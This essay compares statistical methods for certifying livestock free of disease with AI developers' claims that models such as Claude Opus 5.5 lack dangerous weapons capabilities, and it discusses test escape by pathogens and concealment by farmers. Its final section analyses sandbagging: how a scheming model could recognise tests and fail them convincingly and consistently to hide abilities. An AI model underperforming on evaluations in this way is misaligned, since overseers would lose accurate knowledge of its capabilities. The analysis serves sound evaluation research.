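# Where the comparison between certifying freedom from disease and certifying the absence of dangerous AI capabilities breaks down

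## How animals are certified free of disease, and the parallel claim about AI models

Freedom from disease is the claim that an infection is absent from a herd, region or country, or present only below a stated level. Much of the trade in live animals depends on this claim, because a country that can show freedom from an infection may sell cattle to other free countries without restriction. The World Trade Organization bases its rules for this on guidelines from the World Organisation for Animal Health, the intergovernmental body for animal disease, and the European Union has its own regulations. Over about forty years, epidemiologists have developed statistical methods that let an authority calculate how many animals to test, how accurate the tests must be, and how confident it can be after a run of negative results.

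AI developers now make a similar claim about their models. Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon. If the tests find too little evidence of a capability, the developer reports that the model lacks it. A veterinary officer with 300 negative blood samples and a developer whose model failed a set of weapons tasks both want to know what they can conclude from looking for something and not finding it.

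How far the veterinary answer applies to AI is less clear. Unlike a virus, a model may underperform on a test on purpose. Its abilities can also grow after the test, once somebody connects it to outside tools. Finally, a veterinarian judges a herd against thousands of others, but there is no population of comparable models from which to estimate how common a dangerous capability is. Each objection concerns a particular step of the veterinary inference, so the inference needs to be explained first.

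### What proof of absence would take

Proving that a population is free of an infection would require testing every animal at the same time with a test that never errs. No such test exists, and nobody can test a whole national herd at once. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024), a survey of the field that centres on cattle, therefore treats absolute proof as impossible and describes the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence".

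For at least one disease, European rules have replaced the idea of a disease-free country with "negligible risk". Classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, incubates for a long time, no test can detect it in a living animal, and susceptibility varies with an animal's genes. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* recounts that the European Commission dropped the idea of a "scrapie-free" member state from its rules in 2013.

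People have to agree on what counts as a positive, called the case definition, before they can count negatives. The 2024 review lists it among the things to fix in advance, along with the population, the period and the lowest level of infection worth detecting. Bovine viral diarrhoea, a common cattle infection, shows why defining a case can be difficult. Some calves catch the virus in the womb and stay infected for life. They shed huge amounts of virus but produce no antibodies, so an antibody test misses them. Other animals are infected for a few weeks and carry antibodies for years. Unborn calves with the lifelong form matter a great deal for the spread of the disease, and no current test can find them before birth. Whether a herd counts as infected depends on which of these animals the definition includes, so two countries with identical cattle could report different results if their definitions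 differed.

Tests also introduce errors. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it is positive when the condition is present, and its specificity is the probability that it is negative when the condition is absent. Both apply to a particular unit, either an animal or a herd, and a figure for one does not translate directly into a figure for the other. Suppose a farmer has removed every infected animal from a herd. Several of the remaining cows may still correctly test positive for antibodies because they were exposed to the virus in the past and are now immune. A veterinarian who reads those results as a sign of current infection in the herd will be wrong, and the herd may be quarantined or slaughtered unnecessarily.

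In a country thought to be free of a disease, however, veterinarians mostly leave false positives out of the calculation, because they investigate every positive result until they have either confirmed it or shown it to be an error. The usual method therefore assumes that the surveillance programme as a whole has a specificity of 100%, even if the individual test does not. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, which estimated whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a dangerous fox tapeworm, states this assumption and a second one, that every final result is negative. If a case is confirmed, the country can no longer claim to be free of the disease, and the calculation no longer applies. The assumption of perfect specificity fails where nobody runs confirmatory tests, or where the infection is endemic (constantly present).

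### Presuming that the infection is there

In an ordinary statistical test, the null hypothesis is that there is nothing to find, and the researcher keeps it unless the data are strong evidence against it. A drug trial, for example, starts by assuming that the drug has no effect. Veterinary epidemiologists start instead from the null hypothesis that the infection is present, and their survey has to produce enough evidence to reject it.

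"Present" is too vague to test, since an infection in one cow out of ten million is present too. So the authority chooses a figure called the design prevalence: the lowest level of infection that the testing programme is built to detect. The hypotheses then read:

- Null hypothesis: the true prevalence is at or above the design prevalence.
- Alternative: the true prevalence is below the design prevalence.

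The null hypothesis is that the population is infected, so the serious error is to reject it when it is true and declare an infected population free. Statisticians call this a type I error and usually fix its probability beforehand, often at 5%, which limits the chance of missing an infection. If the null hypothesis were instead that the population is free, a country could pass by testing only three animals and finding no evidence of infection.

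The choice of design prevalence is open to argument. For cattle herds, European rules let a country keep its status as officially free of brucellosis, a bacterial disease that also infects people, if it can show that at least 99.8% of herds are free. That suggests a design prevalence of 0.2%. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* instead used 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.02% to keep a margin of safety, because by the time infection reaches 0.2% of herds, the country has already lost its status and its export markets. A lower figure requires more testing but lets the authority catch an outbreak while it is still cheap to eliminate. Veterinarians can also defend a low figure by arguing that an infection spreads and will seldom stay below it for long. That argument has no obvious equivalent for a single AI model.

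A negative survey therefore supports the claim that prevalence is below the design prevalence, and "free" is shorthand for this. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, reports separate probabilities for low prevalence and freedom. The first is the probability that fewer than 0.2% of herds were infected, which allows for a few infected herds. The second, which it calls the probability of freedom, is calculated at a design prevalence of 0.02%.

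### The arithmetic of a negative survey

How likely is a survey to find the infection if it is there? Take one animal at random from a large population. With probability p, the design prevalence, it carries the infection. If it does, the test picks this up with probability Se, the test sensitivity. The chance that this one animal gives a true positive is therefore p × Se, and the chance that it does not is 1 − p × Se. With n animals, each drawn independently, the chance that every one of them comes back negative is that number multiplied by itself n times. Surveillance sensitivity, the probability that the whole programme finds at least one case if the infection is present at the design prevalence, is what remains:

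SSe = 1 − (1 − p × Se)^n

An authority usually works the formula backwards. It decides on the surveillance sensitivity it wants and solves for the number of animals:

n = ln(1 − SSe) / ln(1 − p × Se)

For a design prevalence of 5%, a perfect test and a target of 95%, this gives 58.4, so the authority tests 59 animals. For a design prevalence of 1% and a test with 90% sensitivity, it gives 331.4, so the authority tests 332. Most of the increase comes from the lower prevalence, since even a perfect test would require 299 animals at 1%.

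The formula does not include the population's size, so as long as the sample is a small part of the whole, testing 59 animals gives the same confidence in a region with ten thousand cattle as in a country with ten million. Population size begins to matter as the claim approaches literal absence. A veterinarian with a perfect test has to test 190 animals in a herd of 200 to have a 95% chance of catching a single infected one. The Danish distinction also greatly changes the sample size needed at a national scale. With a perfect test and a very large number of herds, "below 0.2%" requires testing about 1,500 herds and "below 0.02%" about 15,000.

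The formula depends on the draws being independent. Animals on one farm share air, feed and visitors, so if one is infected, the others probably are too. Fifty negative tests from cows in a single barn are therefore much weaker evidence of freedom from disease than fifty from cows on fifty different farms. Epidemiologists dealt with this early on by sampling in stages, first herds and then animals within each herd.

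### From a clean survey to a probability of freedom

A surveillance sensitivity of 95% is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the country is free. It is a statement about what the survey would do if the infection were present. To get to the probability that the infection is absent, one needs a starting point, the prior probability, which is how likely the claim seemed before the results came in. Bayes' theorem then combines the two. Writing PriorInf for the prior probability of infection at the design prevalence or above, and assuming no false positives, the probability of freedom after a negative survey (the posterior probability) is:

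PFree = (1 − PriorInf) / [(1 − PriorInf) + PriorInf × (1 − SSe)]

If 1,000 countries, half of them infected, each run a survey with a sensitivity of 0.95, all 500 disease-free countries will test negative. The surveys will find the disease in 475 of the infected countries and miss it in the other 25. Of the 525 countries with a clean survey, 500, or 95.2%, will be free of the disease.

The 95.2% is close to 95% only because the prior was 50:50. If only one country in ten had been free to begin with, the same clean survey would give 69.0%, and if nine in ten had been free, it would give 99.4%. Practitioners often start from 0.5 because they do not know the true figure, but that is still an assumption.

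The result also ages. Between one survey and the next, somebody may import an infected bull or a wild boar may cross a border. If PIntro is the probability of a new introduction during the period, the probability of infection at the start of the next period is:

PriorInf (next) = PInf + PIntro − PInf × PIntro

where PInf is the probability of infection left over after the last survey. (The last term avoids counting twice the case in which the infection was there already and also came in again.) With 4.8% left over and a 1% chance of introduction, the probability of infection rises to 5.7%, and the probability of freedom slips from 95.2% to 94.3%.

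That lower figure becomes the prior for the next survey. A second clean result with the same sensitivity raises the probability of freedom to 99.7%, so confidence grows from survey to survey even though some is lost each year. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, which applied these methods to polio in Australia, found that confidence levels off at a maximum if the chance of introduction is lower than the surveillance sensitivity and both stay constant. In the example here, the probability of infection before each new survey settles at PIntro divided by SSe, about 1.1%, so even after a century of clean surveys an authority would still begin each year with a 98.9% probability of freedom.

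PIntro, the probability that the disease is introduced, is the least well-supported number in the calculation. A disease-free country has few or no past introductions to count, and any that did occur happened under different conditions. The 2024 review calls PIntro almost impossible to estimate from data and suggests treating it as a belief, which may or may not be well founded.

Estimates of sensitivity have a related weakness. Testing an uninfected population produces only true negatives and occasional false positives, which do not show how well the tests detect infection. Sensitivity has to be estimated from places where the infection still circulates or from expert opinion. If the experts were too optimistic, the error may never be discovered, because even a missed outbreak is compatible with any sensitivity below 100%. Veterinary certification is therefore considerably less secure than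 its precise figures suggest, and a comparison with AI should not hold AI developers to a standard that veterinarians do not meet.

### Scenario trees, and asking for confidence instead of procedure

So far the survey has been a simple random sample, but real evidence is more mixed. A country may have blood samples from farms, inspections at slaughterhouses and reports from vets who saw a sick animal by chance, and only the blood samples resemble a statistical sample. Until 2007, authorities either analysed the representative surveys statistically and left out the rest, or considered all the evidence and gave a qualitative opinion. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced what is now the standard method for quantifying all the evidence.

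A scenario tree starts from the presumption that the country is infected at the design prevalence, and maps every route by which a single animal or farm could come to the authority's attention. Some of its branching points divide the population into groups with different risks, such as farms that buy in many animals and farms that do not. The next branching point is whether the animal is infected, with a probability derived from the design prevalence. The rest are steps of detection, such as whether the farmer notices symptoms and calls a vet, whether the vet takes a sample, and whether the laboratory test comes back positive. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the probability that one infected animal or farm is detected, and the formula above turns that into a sensitivity for the whole activity.

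Each such activity is a surveillance system component, which *Vaccination of poultry against highly pathogenic avian influenza* defines as any activity that could detect the disease if it occurred, whether or not it was designed to. The detection probabilities of several components can be combined. If slaughterhouse inspection would find the infection with probability 0.8 and farm sampling with probability 0.7, and the two are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the probability that at least one finds it is 0.94. Martin, Cameron and Greiner also cover components that are not independent, in which case the combined probability is lower.

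Dividing herds into risk groups lets an authority test far fewer of them. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* used a scenario tree to choose farms for the yearly Swiss survey of two viral cattle diseases, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis and enzootic bovine leukosis. The model used a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds and a herd test sensitivity of 99.3% for rhinotracheitis. With those inputs, a simple random sample would need 1,507 herds for the survey to reach a target sensitivity of 95%. But 28.6% of Swiss farms moved animals in a way that experts thought made infection about four times as likely. If they were right, the expected prevalence is about 0.43% on those farms and about 0.11% on the others. An authority that sampled only the riskier farms would then need 700 herds for the same survey sensitivity. (This simplified calculation uses one risk factor; the actual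 model for rhinotracheitis had five.) The saving depends on the factor of four, which was an expert estimate with a range from two to six.

Once different kinds of evidence yield the same kind of number, a regulator no longer has to prescribe the procedure. EU rules have often been input-based, meaning that they set the number of samples, the sampling scheme and the test. An output-based standard instead specifies the confidence that a country must reach and leaves the method open, so a country of small mountain farms and a country of large feedlots can test quite differently and still produce comparable claims. The required output may be a surveillance sensitivity, a probability of freedom, or an expected cost of error, which is the probability of a wrong declaration multiplied by what the mistake would cost. Expected cost reflects that missing foot-and-mouth disease is more serious than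 missing a mild infection, but the cost of an undetected outbreak is hard to predict, and in practice most studies report one of the other two measures.

### The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

AI developers publish their claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and report how the company tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model released on September 22, 2026, makes such a claim about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which concerns known weapons, if it could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make one. For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether the model could stand in for the rare experts such a project would need. The company treats Opus 5.5 as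 having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

The tests behind such a finding depend on elicitation, the use of prompting, tools or training to bring out a model's best performance. A model may answer a weapons question badly because it lacks the knowledge, because the tester asked badly, or because it refused. Testers use elicitation to try to rule out the last two explanations. In its summary of the results on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says that it ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in its products, so that the effect of a filter would not be mistaken for an inability. A model could also hold back because it suspects it is being tested, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models state this suspicion more often than any other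 recent Claude model.

Anthropic treats the two thresholds quite differently. For CB-1, it presumes that a model has the capability until someone shows otherwise, which is close to the veterinary null hypothesis. Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from earlier in September, that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. It assumed that Mythos 5.1 did, because it had assumed the same of earlier, weaker models. The company deploys safeguards to match, including filters that block requests in real time.

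Anthropic makes a positive case that Opus 5.5 lacks the CB-2 capability. The model tested about as well as Mythos 5.1, and specialists who probed both found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that a user without expertise in the field would not notice. Anthropic concludes from these weaknesses that the model cannot substitute for scarce human experts.

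A veterinarian would find this argument unfamiliar. No one reports a number of negative samples, because the tests did not come back negative in the veterinary sense. The model did part of the work, and the specialists judged that part to be insufficient. An animal is either infected or not, even if a test gives the wrong result, whereas a capability comes in degrees, so its case definition is a threshold on a scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to company policy. The revision may well improve the definition, but a finding of "not reached" in September does not necessarily mean the same thing as one from the previous spring.

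The CB-2 line may not have a definite position. Anthropic does give a number for another of its thresholds, the automation of AI research. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85% on an internal test of engineering problems, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has asked for something similar for CB-2. Anthropic released the successor model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026 and also placed it below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows which result would have changed it. His complaint is fair, because a veterinary survey with no stated design prevalence couldn't be interpreted, however many animals it covered.

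The results he quotes from the Mythos 5.2 system card also indicate the scale of this testing. Experts worked with the model on two research scenarios, with sixteen participants in each. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 said they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no submission to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the same kind of finding for the previous model, likewise notes the dependence on evaluations that take a lot of human labour.

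Sixteen is a small sample by veterinary standards. Even if each participant counted as an independent attempt with a yes-or-no result, sixteen failures would rule out only success rates above 17%, at 95% confidence. A model that enabled one expert in ten to succeed would still pass such a test nearly one time in five (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.185).

The teams working with Mythos 5.2 also reported significant operational problems. The passages Mowshowitz quotes attribute these partly to the product and its tools rather than to the model's ability. In veterinary terms, such problems reduce the test's sensitivity, just as a sample from an infected animal can test negative if it spoils on the way to the laboratory.

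Anthropic assessed its smaller models by comparing them with Opus 5.5. It found Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 weaker on most tests and concluded that they do not reach CB-2 either. For Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated tests, without human experts or participants. But Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 did better than the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

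Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 but still released it with expanded safeguards that restrict access to biology research that could be used for good or harm. Similarly, a country can keep its border inspections after declaring itself free of a disease. In both cases, the precautions reduce the harm if the finding is wrong.

The table pairs each veterinary quantity with its nearest AI counterpart.

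| Veterinary quantity | Nearest AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | A capability threshold, such as CB-2 | Fair, though a capability comes in degrees |
| Test sensitivity | Chance that well-elicited tests reveal a capability the model has | Doubtful: the model may hold back |
| Test specificity | Chance that a model without the capability tests negative | Fair: testers can re-examine a high score |
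| Design prevalence | Lowest success rate or degree of help that the tests can detect | Doubtful: nothing spreads within a single model |
| Number of animals | Number of tasks, attempts or participants | Doubtful: attempts on one model are not independent |
| Prior probability | Belief before testing, drawn from earlier models | Doubtful: few comparable cases |
| Probability of introduction | Chance that new tools or further training add the capability after the test | Doubtful: no record from which to estimate it |
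| Output-based standard | A required level of confidence, whatever the tests | Possible in principle |

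## How infections escape tests without hiding

Veterinarians can treat a test's sensitivity as a known number partly because pathogens do not hide from tests. Taken literally, this is false. Infections escape tests all the time, and some strains have probably spread because a common test missed them. The claim holds only in a narrower sense, which depends on why the test fails:

- Passive escape: the infection does not produce what the test looks for, or does not produce it yet. The same would be true if nobody had invented the test.
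- Selection by testing: doctors or vets treat or remove the cases that a test finds, so the strains that it misses become more common. No individual organism changes its behaviour.
- Response to the test: an individual behaves differently because somebody is testing it.

Pathogens escape passively, and testing can select for the ones that do. Only the animals' owners respond to the test.

### Infections that leave nothing for a test to find

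Antibody tests miss some calves infected with bovine viral diarrhoea in the womb, which is a clear case of passive escape. *Modeling the potential risk factors of bovine viral diarrhea prevalence in Egypt* places the critical period in the first four months of fetal development. The immune system is still learning which proteins belong to the body at that stage, and it usually comes to tolerate the virus as if it were one of them. If the virus crosses the placenta later in pregnancy, the cow may abort, or give birth to a deformed calf or to a normal one with antibodies.

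Repeating the antibody test on a persistently infected calf does not help, because the cause of the first negative result is still present. If a test detects 90% of infected cattle and its misses are random, a second round would leave only 1% undetected. But if the missed 10% are all persistently infected calves, they would still be undetected after ten more rounds.

A laboratory has to look for the virus instead. *High prevalence of persistently infected animals from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Colombian cattle, first tested blood for antibodies and excluded every animal that had them. It then tested ear tissue from 260 antibody-negative cattle for the virus's genetic material.

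Belgium built a national eradication programme on virus testing in 2015. Farmers take a small piece of ear from each calf when they register it at birth, and a laboratory tests the sample. *First Results in the Use of Bovine Ear Notch Tag* cites an earlier Belgian survey in which two tests gave very different results for the same population: an estimated 32.9% of cattle had antibodies, but only 0.3% carried viral proteins. *Evaluation of a commercial Erns-capture ELISA for detection of BVDV* identifies persistently infected calves as the main source of infection in a herd, so that 0.3% matters most for control.

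Virus tests in cattle detect both passing and persistent infections, so a single positive result can't distinguish them. *Implementation of immunohistochemistry on frozen ear notch tissue samples* therefore advises taking a second sample three to four weeks after the first. By then a passing infection should have cleared, while a persistently infected animal still carries the virus.

After the first illness, the DNA of bovine herpesvirus 1, which causes infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, remains in the animal's nerve cells and makes few or no new virus particles. A nasal swab taken during this latent period does not detect the virus, but a blood test identifies most carriers because they still have antibodies. A few carriers have no detectable antibodies, including some calves that caught the virus while antibodies from their mother's milk still protected them. Both tests miss these animals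 until the virus becomes active again, which can happen under stress or when a veterinarian deliberately reactivates it.

Paratuberculosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, escapes tests because it develops slowly. Cattle usually catch it as calves but may show no symptoms for years. Early in the infection, they shed few bacteria in their dung and their immune system responds mainly with cells rather than antibodies, so dung and blood tests tend to come back negative. Repeated testing does help here, because the infection progresses between tests. A cow that tests negative at two years old may test positive at four, so a herd needs several clean rounds over several years before its negative results are good evidence that it is free of infection.

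An epidemiologist who knows how an infection develops can predict these gaps and give each stage its own branch in a scenario tree, with its own probability of detection.

### When testing favours the strains it misses

The best-documented examples of selection by testing come from human medicine. In 2006, cases of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, fell unexpectedly by 25% in Halland, a county on Sweden's west coast. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* recounts how two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, investigated the drop by running samples through the laboratory's usual test, made by Abbott, and another that detected a different gene. Thirteen percent of the samples were positive only on the second test.

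The Abbott test and a widely used rival from Roche both detected a stretch of DNA on the bacterium's plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. The plasmid is an attractive target because each bacterium carries several copies. The new variant's plasmid had lost 377 DNA letters, including the stretch that both tests relied on. A third test, from Becton Dickinson, detected another part of the plasmid and still worked.

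Swedish counties had chosen among these tests before anyone knew of the variant, which created a natural experiment. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues compared counties that used Abbott or Roche tests with counties that used Becton Dickinson's in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (2008). Between the first half of 2004 and the first half of 2006, the share of positive results fell from 7.8% to 6.7% in the Abbott and Roche laboratories and from 7.9% to 7.8% in the Becton Dickinson laboratories. The researchers then examined samples from twelve counties with methods that could detect the variant. The variant made up 20% to 64% of chlamydia cases in the Abbott and Roche counties and 7% to 19% in the Becton Dickinson counties. By one estimate, about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006.

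Patients with a false negative result got no treatment and could infect others, while patients with ordinary chlamydia were treated. That would give the variant an advantage wherever laboratories used the Abbott or Roche test. The difference between the counties fits this explanation, but the variant may simply have reached some counties earlier. Herrmann and colleagues also wondered whether missed diagnoses could explain a share as high as the 64% they found in the county of Dalarna, and left open the possibility that the variant also had some biological advantage.

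The variant's later decline makes a large biological advantage unlikely. Some counties changed tests in late 2006, and in 2008 Abbott and Roche introduced redesigned tests that could detect the variant. In two counties that had used Roche's test, the variant's share fell from 56% in 2007 to 6.5% in 2015. It also fell in two counties that used Becton Dickinson's test, from 19% to 5.2%, perhaps because fewer infections were arriving from the rest of Sweden. A strain that owed its success mainly to its own biology should have kept its share after the tests improved. There is therefore a strong case that testing caused much of the spread, though nobody ran a controlled experiment.

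A test can miss infections without causing the fall in reported cases that gave warning in Halland. In 2019, Finnish laboratories found more than 200 chlamydia infections that another common test, the Aptima Combo 2, had missed or could not classify. *The Finnish New Variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* traced the failure to a change in a single DNA letter, present in 39 of the 40 samples that the researchers sequenced. National case numbers had not fallen, but when the researchers reviewed old negative results, they found that faint signals just above the usual background had been growing more common since 2014. The variant may therefore have spread for about five years before anyone noticed.

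Malaria parasites may have undergone the same kind of selection on a larger scale. Most rapid tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, detect a protein called HRP2 in a drop of blood. Parasites that have lost the hrp2 gene do not make the protein. Many of the tests also react to a similar protein, HRP3, so a parasite escapes detection most reliably if it has lost the hrp3 gene too. Researchers first described such parasites in 2010, in samples from Peru.

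Eritrea changed its national testing policy in 2016 after finding many patients whose infections the tests had missed, which raised concern in neighbouring Ethiopia. In *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021) studied 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities near the country's borders. Everyone took two rapid tests for the parasite protein HRP2, one of which also detected a second parasite protein. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for *falciparum*, 361 (13.3%) were positive only for the second protein. In a subset of these samples that underwent genetic analysis, 72.7% lacked the hrp2 gene. The study multiplied the two percentages to estimate that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of *falciparum* cases because of the deletion. The figure was 1.1% in the Gambella region and 14.9% in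 Tigray. *A Countrywide Survey of hrp2/3 Deletions and kelch13 Mutations Co-occurrence in Ethiopia* analysed 233 samples from seven regions and found complete deletions in about 22%.

Switching tests involved a trade-off, because tests for the other protein were generally less sensitive. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to switch once deletions cause false negatives in at least 5% of symptomatic patients with *falciparum* malaria. MESA (2025), a malaria research alliance, explains that near this threshold HRP2 tests may begin to miss more cases than the alternatives would. Ethiopia changed its policy in 2022. In April 2026, WHO approved three new rapid tests designed to address the problem.

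There is good genetic evidence that selection favoured the hrp2 deletion. When malaria parasites reproduce sexually inside a mosquito, they exchange pieces of DNA, so over many generations the DNA around an old mutation comes to differ between parasites. Feleke and colleagues found that parasites with the hrp2 deletion had almost identical DNA across all 28,000 letters they examined around it. This suggests that the deletion arose once and spread quickly. The DNA around the hrp3 deletions varied much more, so those are probably older or arose several times.

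It is less certain that testing caused the deletions to spread. Deletions also became common in South America, where rapid tests seldom guided treatment. The lost DNA includes neighbouring genes, and losing one of those may have given the parasites their advantage. Or parasites without HRP2 may cause milder illness, so that fewer patients seek treatment. Feleke and colleagues propose that hrp3 deletions spread first, for unknown reasons, and that treating only people who tested positive then favoured parasites that had also lost hrp2. But they sampled each place only once, so they could not observe whether deletions increased as testing did.

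Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009*, analysed blood collected before HRP2 tests were in wide use. Of 74 usable samples, 21 lacked only hrp3, and two (2.7%) lacked both genes. Testing therefore did not create the deletions, although it may have favoured parasites that already had them. The samples cannot show how much the double deletion spread afterwards, because the 95% confidence interval is wide (about 0.3% to 9.4%) and most of the samples came from the southwest, whereas the later study found the most deletions in the north. Testing probably contributed to the spread in Ethiopia, but the evidence is weaker than it is for Swedish chlamydia.

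In both diseases, the selection depends on what people do with the test results. If clinics had only counted cases and treated nobody, a strain that the test missed would have had no advantage. A programme that slaughters every animal that tests positive could create the same selection pressure in livestock.

### Owners who avoid the test

An owner can know that a test is coming and try to evade it. A farmer who fears losing a herd may skip a test, sell a sick animal before the inspector arrives, or kill the animal without reporting it. In the Belgian calf programme, farmers take the samples, so the programme relies on them to sample every calf.

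*Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs* reports a survey of how sheep farmers would respond to possible cases of scrapie. The researchers sent questionnaires to 3,000 farmers and analysed 1,973 replies. 97% of the farmers said they would report a sheep they suspected of having scrapie, and 2% said they would slaughter or kill it.

The answers were quite different for a less obvious case, a sheep that had not recovered from listeriosis. This bacterial infection can cause similar nervous symptoms. Only 21% would report the sheep as a possible scrapie case, 51% would ask a vet to examine it again, and the remaining 28% would cull it.

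Even the 97% may be too high, since it records what farmers said they would do, and farmers inclined to conceal a case may have been less likely to reply. Many of the 28% may simply not have thought of scrapie, so that figure does not measure concealment. But whatever the farmers' motives, if their answers match what they do, a sheep with scrapie that looks like stubborn listeriosis has at most a 72% chance of coming to the attention of a vet or the authorities.

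Governments try to give owners more reason to report disease than to hide it. They commonly compensate owners for animals slaughtered under disease control rules, and they punish owners who fail to report. The European Union's Animal Health Law of 2016 requires keepers to notify the authorities when they suspect certain serious diseases, but leaves the penalties to member states. England combines the two approaches for bovine tuberculosis by reducing an owner's compensation if the herd's test is well overdue.

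Compensation gives farmers less reason to hide an infection. Suppose a farmer would lose a herd worth €100,000 by reporting an infection, and would have a 10% chance of being caught by hiding it. Without compensation, being caught would have to cost more than €1,000,000 in total before hiding the infection became more expensive on average than reporting it. If the government pays €80,000, reporting costs the farmer only €20,000, and the threshold falls to €200,000. But if compensation exceeded the herd's value, an owner could profit from an infection.

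### Why sensitivity can be measured in advance

No known pathogen recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response. A latent herpesvirus reacts to stress in its host, but not to a swab. The Swedish chlamydia variant lacked the same 377 letters of DNA whether or not anyone was testing for it. A laboratory can therefore test samples from animals known to be infected, count how many test positive, and expect a similar detection rate in other animals with the same strain at the same stage of infection. That expectation would not hold for an AI model that behaved differently when it recognised a test.

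Selection can still lower a test's overall sensitivity by changing the mix of strains. If a share w of infections belongs to a strain that the test cannot detect, and the test has sensitivity Se for the rest, its overall sensitivity is:

(1 − w) × Se

In Dalarna, where w was 0.64, even a test that detected every ordinary infection would have found only 36% of all cases. If a test missed the same share of infections in the earlier survey of 332 animals, which was designed for a surveillance sensitivity of 95%, the sensitivity would fall to 66%. Nobody could tell this from the negative results.

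Such changes usually take years, because a strain has to spread from host to host. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* cites an estimate that the Swedish variant emerged between 2000 and 2002, at least four years before its discovery. This gives authorities time to recheck a test's sensitivity, if they keep using a second test with a different target. If every Swedish county had used the Abbott or Roche test, positive results could have fallen across the whole country, and there would have been no unaffected counties for comparison.

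## How a model that conceals its ability changes what tests show

Unlike a pathogen, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and answer differently. If it also has a reason to score low, its developer may record a failure on a task the model could have done.

AI researchers call this sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues define it as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". The low score has to serve a purpose. That purpose may be the model's or its developer's, because either could gain from a test that understates what the model can do.

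### What concealment requires

To hide a dangerous capability from a whole testing programme, a model has to recognise the tests, have a reason to score low, control its performance well enough to fail convincingly, and do so consistently. A model could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". It may be the easiest requirement to meet, because many capability tests look like exams, and customers rarely ask multiple-choice questions about virology. The model may not even need to tell tests from real requests, because it could fail every question about weapons and remain almost as useful to ordinary users, who seldom ask such questions.

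*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developer does not share, has an incentive to hide dangerous abilities. A high score could lead the developer to release the model under closer scrutiny, or not at all. A model without such goals would usually have no reason to hide its abilities, so the probability of concealment depends partly on how likely the model is to have them.

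A model that hides its ability has to control how it fails, which is difficult. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets about 25% right, so a model that gets everything wrong reveals that it knows the answers. To fail convincingly, it has to answer as a weaker model would. But if a developer has set a capability threshold, as Anthropic has with CB-2 for novel weapons, the model only has to appear to be below it, not ignorant of the subject.

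A model that conceals an ability has to do so consistently, because a developer may run hundreds of tests on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If the runs share no memory, the model has to hold back afresh in each one. If it slips in 1% of runs, independently, the chance that it gets through 500 runs without a slip is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A slip that produces one correct answer on a multiple-choice test could be mistaken for luck, but a slip that produces a working attack on a well-protected computer system could not. Concealment is therefore harder on long tasks with a clear result than on exams.

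### Low scores with other causes

A model may fail a test for several reasons other than concealment, the most familiar being refusal. Developers usually deal with this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to turn down harmful requests. Complete refusals are easy to spot, but partial ones can look like poor work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave Claude Opus 5 a set of AI safety research tasks. The model partly refused in 11.1% of cases, according to its system card, which Anthropic published in July 2026. A tester who mistook those answers for honest attempts would have underestimated the model.

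Better prompts and tools should raise a low score if it was caused by weak elicitation, but they may not if the model is concealing its ability, because it can deliberately fail the improved test too.

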